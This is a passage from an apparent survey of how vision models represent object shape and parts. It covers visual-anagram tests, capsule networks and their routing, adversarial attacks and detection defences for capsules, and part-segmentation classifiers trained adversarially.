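Several studies have tested arrangement more directly. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, concluded that the networks of the time encoded short edge segments and how neighbouring edges relate, but not how these fit together into a whole. In a 2022 follow-up, Baker and Elder cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom halves and rejoined them to the tops. This kept nearly all the local contours but changed the overall shape. People became worse at naming the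 animals, but convolutional networks did not. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that silhouettes leave out much of what a viewer would normally see.

Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, distinguished between two ways of moving a part. A relational change alters a relation such as "above" or "beside", as when a handle moves from the side of a container, where a cup has it, to the top, where a bucket has it. A coordinate change moves the part just as far without changing such relations. Earlier experiments had shown that people notice relational changes more. One possible explanation is that relations are good evidence of category,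 so anything that learns to classify objects will become sensitive to them. Malhotra and colleagues tested this by examining the internal states of convolutional networks trained on large sets of objects, and did not find the same sensitivity. Training networks on objects that differed only in their relations did not make them more sensitive to relations in general.

Faces seem to be an exception. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognize faces detected changes in a face's layout as well as in its features. The task may explain the difference. Because all faces have the same parts, measuring the distances between those parts helps a network tell people apart much more than it helps a network tell cars from boats.

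### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far. They used an image generator to make "visual anagrams", pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The generator starts from noise and refines both pictures together. At each step it computes one correction that would make the current picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then applies both to the shared pieces.

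The researchers made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs for which it names both animals correctly:

$$\mathrm{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big].$$

A model that only detects which pieces are present must give the same answer to both pictures, so it can't get both right. Random guessing would get both right in one pair out of 81. Unlike the shape bias, this score can't rise just because a model gets worse at using texture.

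A model could conceivably get a pair right from the seams alone, since different pieces meet there in the two pictures. BagNets are a good check because their patches can straddle a seam but can't extend much further. They got between one and four of the 72 pairs right, even though the best of them classifies 61% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. Many of the newer ones were vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between any two patches.

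| Model | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | category labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | category labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | pictures with captions | 77.8% |

The best models came close to the human score. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 have similar ImageNet accuracy, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the models' relative scores barely changed (a correlation of 0.99).

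Restricting attention in single layers of DINOv2 helps show how the good models do this. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when it could draw only on patches further away. The ViT-B/16 trained only on labels depended less on distant patches. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made from the same pieces had similar internal states even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and two wolves made from different pieces had become similar. At every layer of ResNet-50, sharing pieces affected similarity more than showing the same animal did.

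A high score shows that a model uses arrangement, but not that it represents parts. The pieces are arbitrary squares, and the same square might contain an ear in one picture and a foot in the other. A model that compared the whole picture with stored views, as in the rival account of human vision, could pass the test without representing an ear or a foot separately. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how models build objects from parts. The older networks had part-like features but largely ignored arrangement. The newer ones use arrangement, but this test doesn't show whether they have a structural description or a good memory for whole shapes.

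### What narrows the gap

Training seems to matter more than the choice between convolutional networks and transformers. Doshi and colleagues think the successful training methods require a model to relate a small region to the whole image. DINOv2, for instance, trains a network given small crops to match the output of another that sees most of the picture. Captions may have a similar effect, because the model has to match a crop to a description of the whole scene. But the caption-trained SigLIP also learned from far more pictures than the labels-only transformer, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

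How a transformer encodes position also makes a large difference. The standard ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each location in the grid, scored 23.6%. Versions with rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the offset between two patches, scored 51.4%, still trained on category labels alone. Rotary embeddings are a small step towards representing relations explicitly, although an offset between two patches is much simpler than a relation such as "the handle is on top of the cylinder".

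Researchers disagree about whether masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden regions of a picture, use the arrangement of parts. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed models and people a photograph and two versions with the same local texture but a scrambled layout, and asked for the odd one out. People were right 85.5% of the time, an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%, and a masked autoencoder 93.7%. Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, saw a shift from pieces to whole animals in the best models, and conclude that filling in pixels is not enough by itself to produce it. The odd-one-out test may be easier, since the same algorithm made both scrambled pictures and a model might group them by traces the algorithm left.

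Better training also helps older designs. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled the 6 × 6 grid, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, compared with 28% for the standard version. They chose most of the test pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them confidently, which should, if anything, have helped the standard network.

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that large models use shape much more than the networks of 2018 did, but still not quite as people do. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of transformers to separate objects from backgrounds. For most models, the classifiers still worked when the experimenters replaced the textures at random. Networks have more trouble joining up broken outlines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared 50 people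 with more than 1,000 models on fragmented drawings, and most models struggled with drawings that people found relatively easy.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also seem to give parts less weight than people do. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave objects invented names, altered the objects step by step, and asked people and models to rate from 1 to 7 whether the name still applied. Both were more sensitive to added or missing parts than to a change of style. But when many parts were removed or the shape was heavily distorted, people's average rating fell below 3, while most models stayed between 4 and 6.

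### Arrangement and resistance to attack

If attending to arrangement made networks hard to fool, models with high anagram scores should resist attacks, and adversarially trained models should have high anagram scores. The second prediction failed when Doshi and colleagues tested ten versions of ResNet-50 trained with $L_2$ budgets from 0 to 5. Shape bias rose with the budget, but the anagram-based configural shape score stayed flat. The earlier *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) used a different measure, which is higher for networks that tolerate shifts, rotations and changes of size but not scrambling. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 0.511 but raised this index by only 0.08. Adversarially trained networks apparently learn to rely less on fragile texture without learning much more about how objects fit together.

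The evidence on the first prediction is less direct. Across the 86 models, the anagram score correlated strongly with accuracy on noisy pictures (0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias). But random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, and Doshi and colleagues did not attack the models. The high-scoring models also differ from the rest in size and training data. The best available indication of how they would perform under attack comes from ordinary CLIP, which belongs to the same family of caption-trained transformers as the top scorers. It lost all its accuracy under attack in the *Double Visual Defense* experiments.

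A transformer that combines distant patches correctly can still be vulnerable to attack, because it has to compute what each patch contains and an attacker can target that step. If a small perturbation makes the network detect a paw where there is a hoof, locating that part accurately won't correct the mistake.

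## Capsule networks

Capsule networks have a mechanism for recording which parts form which object. Ordinary image networks can learn to detect parts, but nothing in their design makes them record this. Capsule networks come mainly from the work of Geoffrey Hinton. In 1979 he published evidence that people form structural descriptions of objects they imagine, and in 2011 he and two colleagues proposed capsules.

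### Votes and agreement

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced CapsNet, the version that most later researchers have tested. A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents the probability that an entity, such as a handle, is present. Its direction represents the entity's properties, such as position, size and orientation. If the handle turns, the vector should change direction but keep its length.

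Capsules in one layer make predictions about capsules in the next. Suppose that lower capsule $i$ has found a handle and outputs the vector $u_i$. For each higher capsule $j$, such as "cup", the network multiplies this vector by a learned matrix:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i.$$

The result is a vote for the pose a cup must have if this handle belongs to it. The matrix $W_{ij}$ is meant to hold the fixed spatial relation between the part and the whole.

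Each higher capsule adds up its votes, using weights $c_{ij}$, and then "squashes" the total:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}.$$

Squashing changes a vector's length but not its direction. It shrinks short vectors almost to zero and long ones to slightly less than 1, so that the length can serve as a probability.

The weights come from a procedure called routing by agreement. Each connection has a score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero. A softmax turns the scores into weights, so that the weights leaving each lower capsule add up to 1. After computing $v_j$, the network raises the score of each connection according to how well the vote matched the outcome:

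$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + v_j\cdot\hat{u}_{j|i}.$$

The network then repeats the calculation with the new weights. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes.

Suppose that a capsule network has to tell Biederman's cup from his bucket, and that one lower capsule has found an upright cylinder and another has found a handle at its side. Each vote has two numbers, the first for "upright" and the second for "lying on its side". If the object is a cup, both parts imply that it is upright, so both capsules vote (1, 0). If it is a bucket, the cylinder still implies that it is upright, so the cylinder's capsule votes (1, 0), but a handle at the side implies that the bucket is lying on its side, so the handle's capsule votes (0, 1).

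On the first pass all the weights are 0.5. The cup's total is (1, 0), which has length 1, and squashing halves it to (0.5, 0). The bucket's total is (0.5, 0.5), and squashing reduces it to about (0.24, 0.24), with length 0.33. The cup's output has a product of 0.5 with each of its votes, and the bucket's has a product of 0.24 with each of its own. Adding these to the scores gives both parts a weight of $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{0.24}) \approx 0.57$ towards the cup. Two more passes widen the difference:

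| Pass | Weight towards cup | Weight towards bucket | Length of cup vector | Length of bucket vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Both interpretations include the same two parts. The network classifies the object as a cup because the pose predictions from the two parts match for a cup. The design represents the arrangement of parts through this matching.

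CapsNet classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures. Two convolutional layers produce 1,152 "primary" capsules of eight numbers each, which vote for ten capsules of 16 numbers each, one per digit. Training pushes the length of the correct digit's vector above 0.9 and the other lengths below 0.1. A decoder network redraws the picture from the correct digit's capsule alone, which encourages that capsule to keep details such as slant and stroke thickness. Nobody labels any parts, so training alone determines what the primary capsules detect.

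In 2018 Hinton, Sabour and Frosst replaced this procedure with EM routing, named after expectation-maximization, a statistical method for finding clusters. Each capsule has a matrix for its pose and a separate number for its presence. The network treats votes as points and higher capsules as clusters. It alternates between assigning votes to clusters and refitting the clusters to their votes. A higher capsule becomes active when its votes form a tight cluster. *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021) says this version promised fewer parameters and better results on harder datasets such as smallNORB, a set of toy photographs.

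### What capsules promised

Sabour and colleagues expected capsules to recognize objects from new viewpoints. A handle has the same place on a cup whichever way the cup faces, so a matrix that encodes this relation should work for angles absent from training. They also expected the routing weights to form a parse tree, in which each part is linked to the whole it belongs to. A person could use such a tree to see that the network answered "cup" because it found a cylinder and a handle that fitted together.

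The 2017 paper makes no claim about adversarial attacks. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) described capsule networks as more robust than convolutional networks to white-box attacks but equally vulnerable to black-box ones. Robustness seemed plausible because an attacker would have to make many parts agree on the pose of the wrong object. But an advantage that holds only against white-box attacks can also be a sign of gradient masking.

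### Distorted digits

Sabour and colleagues tested the viewpoint claim by training networks on MNIST digits at random positions and testing them on affNIST, which contains digits that have also been slightly rotated, sheared or resized. CapsNet classified 79% of the affNIST digits correctly, compared with 66% for a convolutional baseline. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training both networks once each reached about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits.

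Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, examined which components produced this advantage. They also replaced the original baseline, which passed its features through large fully connected layers that learn separate weights for each position in the picture. The new baseline used the same two convolutional layers as CapsNet, averaged each feature over all positions, and classified the result.

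| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices | 7.5 million | 89.0% |
| CapsNet with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Plain network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

Removing the routing improved both versions of CapsNet, and so did making all the primary capsules share one set of matrices. With both changes, the voting step amounts to a convolution followed by an average, so the best of these capsule networks had almost the same architecture as the plain network. The version with EM routing reached 93.1%, also slightly below the plain network.

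Gu and colleagues attribute the original gap mainly to filter size, since CapsNet's filters were 9 pixels wide and the baseline's only 5. Their figures only partly support this. With 3-pixel filters in both networks, CapsNet did slightly worse than the baseline (61% against 65%), but with 7-pixel filters it did clearly better (76% against 67%). The effect of average pooling is much clearer, because the pooled network beat both at every filter size with results for all three.

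The success of average pooling also suggests that affNIST hardly tests whether a network uses parts. Each feature in the plain network covers an area 17 pixels wide, and an undistorted digit is about 20 pixels wide. A single feature can therefore respond to most of a digit, so there is little need for the network to represent how separate strokes fit together.

Overlapping digits are a better test of assigning parts to wholes, because the network has to decide which strokes belong to which digit. In the original experiments, CapsNet had an error rate of 5.2% on this task, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. Routing seems to help, since removing it lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 90.1% in experiments by Gu and colleagues. Average pooling did badly because it mixes the two digits together. But an ordinary network with fully connected layers and large filters reached 97.1% accuracy,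 compared with 95.2% for CapsNet. Gu and colleagues conclude that CapsNet did well because it had more capacity to fit the task, though they add that no single convolutional network beat it on everything.

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with ResNet20, a small standard network. DeepCaps scored slightly higher on shifted, rotated and resized CIFAR-10 photographs (78.7% against 75.8%), but ResNet20 did much better on distorted digits (96.4% against 87.6%). Cutting the routing to a single pass, which leaves all the votes equally weighted, raised the DeepCaps score on the distorted photographs to 79.9%.

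### Attacks on capsule networks

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, trained capsule and convolutional networks to nearly the same clean accuracy, for instance 88.2% on CIFAR-10, and measured how large a change each of four attacks needed. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from a picture the network already gets wrong and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The universal attack looks for one perturbation that works on many pictures.

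The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network. A larger number means the network was harder to fool. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.40 / 1.82 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 / 3.26 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 1.38 / 0.72 |
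| DeepFool | 1.07 / 2.02 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Universal | 6.71 / 11.45 | 2.46 / 8.59 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Capsule networks were harder to fool than convolutional networks under all four attacks on MNIST, but easier to fool under three of them on CIFAR-10. Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks are not more robust in general. The SVHN results may also point to gradient masking, because the capsule network was about twice as robust as the convolutional one against DeepFool, which follows gradients, but less robust against the boundary attack, which doesn't use them.

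Marchisio and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about capsules. They compared DeepCaps with ResNet20 and with a convolutional network of the same depth as DeepCaps but without capsules. Under PGD, DeepCaps was more accurate than the matched network on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.005, it kept 37.5% accuracy while ResNet20 fell to 1.4%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.05, ResNet20 did better, keeping 86.8% accuracy while DeepCaps fell to 1.2%. The two studies therefore differ on whether capsules help and on which datasets favour them.

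The attacks in *RobCaps* were fairly weak. A budget of 0.005 is about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 ran for only five iterations. That attack still made every network misclassify every picture, though DeepCaps needed a larger change (0.34, compared with 0.23 for the matched network and 0.12 for ResNet20). Adversarial training made DeepCaps more robust, but Marchisio and colleagues did not report adversarially training the ordinary networks.

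They also found that routing contributed little to the robustness. Without the repeated routing passes, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a larger change on CIFAR-10 (0.46 instead of 0.34) and fooled DeepCaps less often on MNIST (74.0% instead of 86.8%). They attribute the robustness to the vectors and the layered features. If they are right, the advantage doesn't come from parts agreeing on a whole, which was the reason for expecting capsules to be robust.

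Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, designed the first attack specifically for this architecture. They put capsules on top of a ResNet-18 and trained the network to 92.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD with a budget of about 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 17.3% and that of the matching convolutional network to zero. They suspected that the repeated routing passes were obscuring the gradients, so their vote attack leaves routing out while it constructs the perturbation. It averages the votes for each class, squashes the average, and changes the image to make the resulting classification wrong. When the complete network, including routing, classified the perturbed images, its accuracy fell to 4.83%.

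Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the difficulty of attacking through the routing. Gu and colleagues also found that on clean images, most primary capsules support the correct class. Under ordinary PGD, most of their votes become nearly perpendicular to that class's output, so they have almost no influence, and the votes for a wrong class become stronger. One perturbation of the whole image can shift many votes together, as in the earlier example of the car with five part detectors.

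Capsule papers have continued to report robustness based on simpler attacks. *MSPCaps* (2025) combines capsules from several image scales and selects the ones whose votes agree best. On CIFAR-10, its largest version kept high accuracy as the perturbation grew, under both one-step and ten-step gradient attacks. The smallest version was less accurate than the original CapsNet once the perturbation budget passed 0.01. Selecting capsules by agreement could obscure gradients just as routing does, so the largest version's robustness still needs to be tested with an attack that bypasses the selection. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) still lists "inherent robustness" to attack among the main advantages of capsules, but acknowledges that earlier capsule networks struggled with backgrounds and texture.

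### Detecting attacks by redrawing the picture

Another defence uses CapsNet's decoder to detect attacks even when they fool the classifier. Frosst and colleagues had the decoder redraw each picture from the capsule of the predicted class. If an attacker has altered a 6 so that the classifier labels it a 1, the decoder draws something like a 1, which differs noticeably from the input. The system flags the input when the distance between the two pictures exceeds a threshold, which Frosst and colleagues set so that 5% of genuine pictures would also be flagged.

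A larger study by Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, measured how often an attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. PGD fooled CapsNet on 99% of MNIST pictures, but the detector caught essentially all of them. The stronger Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it every time and escaped detection 19% of the time. *Kernelized Capsule Networks*, by Killian, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), likewise found that the redrawing error was a better sign of attack than the classifier's uncertainty, but tested only one-step attacks.

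Those attackers were not trying to avoid the detector, so Qin and colleagues built an attack that alternates between pushing the picture towards a wrong label and reducing the redrawing error for that label. On MNIST, the simplest of the three datasets tested, it succeeded without detection on 37.9% of pictures against CapsNet, compared with 87.7% against a convolutional network with the same kind of decoder. The capsule network's advantage was smaller on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), at 75.5% versus 86.0%, and almost disappeared on the house numbers in SVHN, at 97.5% versus 99.5%.

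Qin and colleagues argue that some of these successes shouldn't count, because many of the perturbed house numbers had begun to look like the target digit and a person might have misread them too. Attacks on clothing also succeeded more often between similar classes when the network used capsules, which they take as a sign that capsules rely on features closer to those people use. But they judged the pictures by inspecting random samples and did not test how people would label them. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence also produced perturbations that looked meaningful, yet it failed under adaptive attack.

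Redrawing is also harder for realistic photographs. Two pictures of the same kind of object can differ greatly pixel by pixel, and a capsule for "dog" need not contain information about the furniture behind the dog. Qin and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Gu, Wu and Tresp later combined their vote attack with the two-step method and bypassed the detector.

### Looking for the tree

Researchers hoped people could understand capsules partly because of what single numbers in a capsule represent. When Sabour and colleagues changed one of the 16 numbers in a digit capsule and ran the decoder, the stroke became thicker, the digit wider, or the loop of a 6 larger, depending on the number. This does make the representation easier to understand, but it doesn't depend on routing. Gu, Tresp and Hu gave an ordinary network the squashing function and the same kind of decoder, then measured how concentrated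 its response to a change such as rotation was in a few numbers. The ordinary network's responses were more concentrated than CapsNet's for all six changes they tested, with a score about ten times as high for rotation.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether routing builds a parse tree for each picture. They trained 121 architectures on digits and CIFAR-10, many with several layers of capsules, since a tree of parts and subparts needs more than one level. If routing does build such trees, a capsule should send its output to different wholes in different pictures. They measured how much each capsule's routing weights vary across pictures and converted this into an effective number of destinations. A capsule that sent its output to only one destination in each picture, and to each of 16 destinations equally often across pictures,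 would score 16.

In a network with four routing steps, the average scores were 4.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 3.8. In the middle layers, a capsule sent its output to much the same place whatever the picture showed. Only the last step, where the class labels directly affect training, was somewhat more flexible. All the primary capsules were active for every picture, so their activity didn't show whether a particular part was present. The lengths of the capsule vectors also changed when the experimenters rotated or shifted a digit, although only the directions should have changed.

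Many capsules had also stopped working. In the same network, 56% of the capsules in the third layer and 63% in the fourth were "dead", meaning that their vectors stayed close to zero for every picture. In other networks the share reached 84%. Mitterreiter and colleagues explain this with the gradients that training uses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{u}_{j|i}}\,u_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{u}_{j|i}}\,W_{ij}.$$

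A capsule's matrices change in proportion to its output, and the training signal to its output is proportional to its matrices. Once both are small, neither can grow again. Capsules in the last layer avoid this because training on the labels makes them active. Networks with fixed, equal weights classified more accurately than networks with routing, which fits the results on distorted digits.

These experiments focus on the original form of routing, and some variants may behave differently. But capsule networks in general have been hard to scale up. The best capsule result on ImageNet that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite is 60.1%, at a time when the best transformers and convolutional networks exceeded 90%.

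The original CapsNet has only one routing step, so it doesn't have the problem of static middle layers. Instead, its routing is hard to read because it varies so much from picture to picture. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, rounded the routing weights to a few levels and counted the different patterns leading to the predicted digit. The 10,000 MNIST test pictures produced 8,147 patterns. This measure is crude, since two patterns count as different if a single weight differs, but a person could hardly use so many patterns as a list of explanations.

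Renzulli and colleagues then removed about 85% of the network's parameters during training. The number of patterns fell to about 780, and accuracy stayed at 99.6%. When they overlaid the pictures that had the same pattern, some groups shared recognizable strokes or slants. However, they got these results only by training the network without the decoder, the component that detects attacks. With the decoder, the patterns were about as varied as before, so their method gives up attack detection to simplify the routing.

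### GLOM

Transformers also combine vectors using weights that depend on the image, but they normalize the weights differently. Capsule routing makes the weights leaving each lower capsule add up to 1, so a higher capsule may receive almost nothing. In attention, the weights arriving at each vector add up to 1, so every vector gets some input. Mitterreiter and colleagues point out that attention therefore avoids the problem of dead capsules. Unlike capsule routing, attention doesn't try to build a parse tree.

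In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), Hinton proposed combining the two ideas in a design called GLOM. Every patch of the image has a stack of vectors, one for each level of description. For a patch on a cat's nose, these might describe a nose, a face and a cat. GLOM has no routing and doesn't reserve a capsule for each kind of part. Instead, the network repeatedly updates each vector using its previous value, the vectors directly above and below it, and the vectors at the same level in other patches, giving more weight to those that are already similar. Patches on the same face should gradually settle on the same "face" vector while keeping different vectors for the nose and the eyes. These islands of matching vectors would form the tree, with small islands for parts inside larger ones for wholes.

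Hinton proposed GLOM without building a working system. In 2022, Garau and colleagues built a network based on it, Agglomerator, and trained it on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. GLOM's islands of similar vectors should be easier to inspect than thousands of routing weights, because a researcher can colour them in on the image. The researcher would still need to test whether the classifier relies on the islands, for example by changing the vectors in one of them.

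## A part segmenter followed by a small classifier

Capsule networks have to discover parts for themselves, and it is often unclear what they have found. Designers can avoid this problem by having people outline the parts in the training pictures. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues trained a network that first labels each pixel with a part, such as a bird's wing or a car's tire, and then classifies the object from those labels alone. They compared it with an ordinary network that had the same adversarial training, which makes the comparison much fairer than most in the capsule papers.

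### How the two stages work

The first stage is a segmenter, a network that gives every pixel a score for each part and for the background. Sitawarin and colleagues used DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, built on a ResNet-50. The second stage is a tiny classifier that receives only the scores. The whole model has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for an ordinary ResNet-50, so size can't explain much of the difference between them.

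The classifier works from a short summary of the scores. In the "downsampled" version, the model converts the scores at each pixel to probabilities, which prevents an attacker from giving a few pixels enormous values. It then averages each part's map down to a 4 × 4 grid. The "bounding-box" version describes each part with five numbers: a score for its presence, the row and column of its centre, and its vertical and horizontal spread. If $p(h)$ is the fraction of the part's mass (its total probability) in row $h$, the vertical centre and spread are

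$$\mu = \sum_h p(h)\,h, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_h p(h)\,(h-\mu)^2}.$$

Suppose a wing has 0.2 of its mass in row 1, 0.5 in row 2 and 0.3 in row 3. Its centre is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1. Its spread is the square root of 0.2 × 1.21 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is 0.7. The presence score is the part's average raw score over the pixels that seem to belong to an object. Unlike ROCK, the model is differentiable throughout.

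Both stages learn together. In PGD adversarial training, the loss is

$$L = (1-c_{\text{seg}})\,L_{\text{cls}}(x^*, y) + c_{\text{seg}}\,L_{\text{seg}}(x^*, M).$$

Here $x^*$ is the training picture after an attack meant to make the model predict the wrong class, $y$ is the correct class, and $M$ is the hand-drawn map of parts. The first term penalizes a wrong class and the second penalizes wrong pixel labels, with the weight $c_{\text{seg}}$ setting the balance between them. The attack targets only the class prediction, but the segmenter is still trained to label the parts correctly in the attacked picture.

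### Pictures with outlined parts

The main experiments use Part-ImageNet, which He, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *PartImageNet*. They took about 24,000 pictures from 158 ImageNet classes, sorted the classes into 11 groups such as quadrupeds, birds and cars, and had annotators outline the parts. Each group has its own list of two to five parts. The list for quadrupeds is head, body, foot and tail, and the list for bottles is body and mouth. Horns count as part of the head because many mammals lack them.

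Some boundaries are ambiguous even to people, such as where an animal's head ends and its body begins. He et al. gave each group of classes to one team of annotators to keep such decisions consistent. They also discarded pictures in which occlusion or an awkward viewpoint left no suitable parts to outline, so the dataset contains few of the hardest cases of occlusion.

Sitawarin and colleagues trained their networks to classify pictures into the 11 groups rather than the 158 classes, and they split the pictures at random into training and test sets. The original split puts different classes in each set, so it could have tested whether a network recognizes an unfamiliar kind of quadruped from familiar parts, which would have been closer to a test of systematic generalization.

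They also used two other datasets. They cut out people and vehicles from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and had the networks tell the two apart. They took 3,662 pictures of aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats and dogs from PASCAL-Part.

### One trade-off measured in two ways

The table compares the bounding-box model with ResNet-50. Each pair gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percent.

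| Dataset | Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | Part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet | PGD | 74.7 / 37.7 | 86.5 / 39.2 |
| Part-ImageNet | TRADES | 90.6 / 7.7 | 90.8 / 24.1 |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 79.5 / 68.4 | 94.2 / 69.9 |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7 / 52.5 | 97.1 / 63.0 |
| PASCAL-Part | PGD | 47.1 / 37.8 | 52.2 / 38.5 |
| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2 / 12.6 | 88.5 / 29.5 |

The part model seems to improve mainly clean accuracy with PGD training, by almost 12 points on Part-ImageNet, and mainly adversarial accuracy with TRADES, by 16 points. This difference comes largely from how Sitawarin and colleagues chose the models to compare. For PGD, they trained part models with several values of $c_{\text{seg}}$ and reported one about as robust as the ResNet. For TRADES, they matched the models on clean accuracy.

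Each value of $\beta$ in TRADES gives a different balance of clean and adversarial accuracy. When the two are plotted against each other, the part model's curve is further out than the ResNet's, so the part model has higher clean accuracy at the same adversarial accuracy and higher adversarial accuracy at the same clean accuracy. At about 85.5% clean accuracy, TRADES gave the ResNet 27.1% under attack and the part model 39.0%. This 12-point gain in adversarial accuracy and the 16-point gain in clean accuracy measure the same improvement, so adding them would count it twice.

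A single curve is slightly too simple, because the training method also matters. A ResNet trained with TRADES at $\beta = 2$ had 74.4% clean accuracy and 30.5% accuracy under attack. PGD training gave almost the same clean accuracy but 37.7% under attack.

Without adversarial training, the part model reached 95.4% accuracy on clean Part-ImageNet pictures but 0% under AutoAttack, as the example of the five part detectors would lead us to expect. The ResNet reached 92.9% and 0%. PGD training lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by 18 points and the part model's by only 9, and this smaller loss is the part model's practical benefit.

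The results for the other datasets call for some caution. Cityscapes has only two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time, and Sitawarin and colleagues had to leave out AutoAttack's targeted attacks, which need more classes. PASCAL-Part's training set was small and the segmenter often labelled parts badly, though the part model still did better than the ResNet.

### Where the improvement comes from

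The part model differs from the ResNet in both its architecture and its training labels. To separate the effects of the two, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same architecture without part labels. They also tried labels that are easier to produce: a box around each part, a point at each part's centre, or an outline of the whole object. All the models below were trained with PGD on Part-ImageNet.

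| Model | Extra labels | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Downsampled | none | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Bounding-box | none | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Bounding-box | part centres | 82.6% | 39.7% |
| Downsampled | whole-object outlines | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Downsampled | part boxes | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Downsampled | part outlines | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Bounding-box | part outlines | 86.5% | 39.2% |

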